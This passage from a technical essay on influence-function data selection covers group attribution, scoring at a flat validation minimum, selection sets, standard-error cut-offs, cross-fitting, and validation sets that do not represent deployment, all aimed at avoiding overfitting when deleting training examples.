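*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes a similar failure with small networks retrained on subsets of 500 to 5,000 examples. Choosing the subsets by ordinary influence scores led to higher test loss than choosing them at random. Adding a term for interactions between the selected examples made the chosen subsets better than random ones at every size on both datasets. A score that ignores interactions counts every near-duplicate in full, although the second copy usually adds less than the first.

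### Moving the model to a validation minimum

Ye and colleagues propose changing the model before computing the scores. They prove an upper limit on the share of scores with the wrong sign:

exp(−2μ²/R²)

Here μ measures how far the average scores of truly helpful and truly harmful examples are from zero, and R is the highest validation loss within a certain distance of the current parameters. The limit is lower when the validation loss is low and flat, which is the reason given for looking for a flat minimum.

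The limit provides little reassurance about small validation sets. It applies to the true effect on the given validation set, so it doesn't include the number of validation examples. Removing one training example also typically changes the loss by only a tiny fraction of its value. If μ is on that scale, the limit is close to 1 and rules out almost nothing.

The practical method is more convincing than the theorem. Starting from the trained network, it fine-tunes on the validation set until it reaches a flat minimum. The ordinary influence formula breaks down there, since the validation gradient is close to zero and so are all the scores. Ye and colleagues instead use:

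∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H_V⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H_V is the Hessian of the validation loss. This score is never negative, so zero can't serve as a cut-off. A high score means a model fitted to the validation set would have to change a lot to accommodate the training example. At θ = 2.5 in the four-value example, the 10 scores 56.25, the 1 scores 2.25, and the 2 and 3 score 0.25 each.

On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen correct one 96% of the time. LiSSA achieved 66% at the end of training and 79% at its best checkpoint. The ordinary formula achieved 42% on the fine-tuned model, which is worse than guessing.

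This is strong evidence that the score finds wrong labels when the validation labels are clean. The score is less suitable for predicting whether deleting an example will help. A correctly labelled but unusual example can also have a large gradient at the validation minimum, and the score doesn't separate it from a mislabelled one. The experiments measure detection and relabelling, not test accuracy after deletion.

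### Safeguards with experimental support

The best-supported safeguard is a selection set for choosing the cut-off or the number of steps. It revealed the widening gap in the metagradient experiments, and choosing a step by its loss on that set is a form of early stopping. Comparing ten cut-offs also allows much less overfitting than adjusting 270,679 counts. It still allows some, so the developer also needs an untouched test set. If ten cut-offs were equally good and their measured losses had independent errors, the best of the ten would look about 1.5 standard errors better than it was.

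A selection set can also be too small. With 46 BBH questions, an accuracy of 36% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. To work around this, Engstrom and colleagues found the three steps with the lowest loss on the selection set, then chose among them by accuracy on a larger set that included the examples they had optimised for. This is a sensible compromise with so little data, but it makes the selection less independent of those examples.

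They also used a random quarter of the MMLU validation set, or a random half of the BBH one, for each update. This varies the sampling error between updates, but every subset comes from the same 57 MMLU or 23 BBH examples, and overfitting still occurred.

Keeping some data regardless of its score protects against narrow selections. Jain and colleagues compared taking only the top-ranked examples with taking half from the top and half at random, and the mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning settings. They explain that the scores estimate the benefit of adding an example to a random training set, so they become less accurate as the final set becomes less random. When deleting examples, a developer can similarly limit how much they remove from any class or source.

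Scoring training examples in groups can make the scores less noisy. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025), which selects demonstrations for training robots, found that scores for single examples were often noisy because each example had so little effect on the model. It scored longer segments or whole demonstrations instead. The best group size depended on the dataset, since larger groups give steadier scores but can hide a harmful example among useful ones.

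Averaging scores over training runs reduces the variation between runs but not the sampling error of the validation set, because every run uses the same validation examples. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, retraining on an identical selection changed GSM8K accuracy by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. With that much noise, the difference between two selections has a standard error of 1.5 points even after 16 runs of each, so a developer who compares single runs may well choose the wrong cut-off.

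### Safeguards that follow from the statistics

The arithmetic also supports setting the cut-off in units of standard error, though the experiments above don't test this precaution. The developer computes a training example's score separately for each validation example, or for each of about ten groups of them, and uses the spread of these scores to estimate the standard error of the average score. Ten groups require only ten inverse-Hessian-vector products.

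In the four-value example, the 10 scored +12 and +6 against the two validation values. The average is 9 with a standard error of 3, so the score is three standard errors above zero. After the 10 is gone, the 1 scores 0 and +1, for an average of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5. A cut-off at two standard errors would remove the 10 and keep the 1, which is the best result for the population. (Two values are far too few to estimate a standard error reliably in practice.)

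With many training examples, two standard errors is still a loose cut-off. Among 50,000 examples with no true effect, about 1,100 would pass it by chance, compared with about two at four standard errors. Since the errors are shared, the false alarms would tend to resemble each other, and their number could vary widely. The standard error also leaves out errors from approximating the influence formula.

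Cross-fitting uses the held-out data more efficiently than a single split. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and scores the training examples on four of them. For each of several cut-offs, the developer deletes the worst-scoring examples, retrains and measures the loss on the fifth part. The developer repeats this with each part as the one used for measurement, then chooses the cut-off with the lowest average loss and applies it to scores from all five parts. Trying ten cut-offs takes 50 training runs, which is practical only for small models or short fine-tuning.

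Deleting examples in small batches and rescoring after each batch corrects for changes in the model, but not for sampling error in the validation set. In the four-value example, rescoring after the first deletion made the 1 look harmful. Small batches help if the developer measures the loss on a selection set after each batch and stops when it no longer falls.

Downweighting is easier to reverse than deletion, and a moderate reduction does less harm if the score is wrong. But tuning the weights until validation loss is lowest overfits to the validation set again. Giving the 10 a fifth of its normal weight puts θ at 2.5, the validation minimum, whereas deleting it puts θ at the population mean. Even when the weights change gradually, *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* shows that learning them at the same time as the model parameters can lead to a poor solution in which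 very few examples keep any weight.

### When validation data doesn't represent deployment

All of this assumes that the validation examples come from the same population as the deployment data. If they don't, the validation gradient has a bias as well as sampling error, and the bias doesn't shrink as m grows. Suppose the validation values come from a population with mean 2.5, while the values in deployment average 2. With a million validation values, the score of the training value 1 would be many standard errors above zero, but deleting it would still make the model worse in deployment.

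If the validation set is biased, a selection set from the same source has the same bias, and neither it nor cross-fitting would reveal the problem. A hospital that validates a model on last year's patients from one clinic can't use more of those patients to find out how deleting training examples will affect the model's performance at another clinic. It needs test data from the other clinic, and ideally some validation data too. If the groups are known but their proportions differ between validation and deployment, the developer can weight the validation examples to match deployment, but this doesn't help a group with no validation examples.

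A similar problem arises when validation loss measures something other than the success a developer wants. Dass and colleagues wanted a robot to complete its task, but they needed a differentiable measure, so they used the loss on a few demonstrations of the task. On a simulated task, selecting data by this loss led to only marginally lower final success than selecting it by the robot's actual success rate. This result justifies using the loss for that task, and a developer can run the same kind of check on a small scale before trusting validation loss elsewhere.

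Their training data also came from different robots, cameras and laboratories. A model trained only on that data may fit the new task so poorly that scores computed from it mean little. For their experiments on real robots, they therefore added half of the new demonstrations to the training data while computing the scores, and measured the loss on only the other half. This brings the model closer to its intended use but leaves fewer examples for validation, so the scores become noisier.
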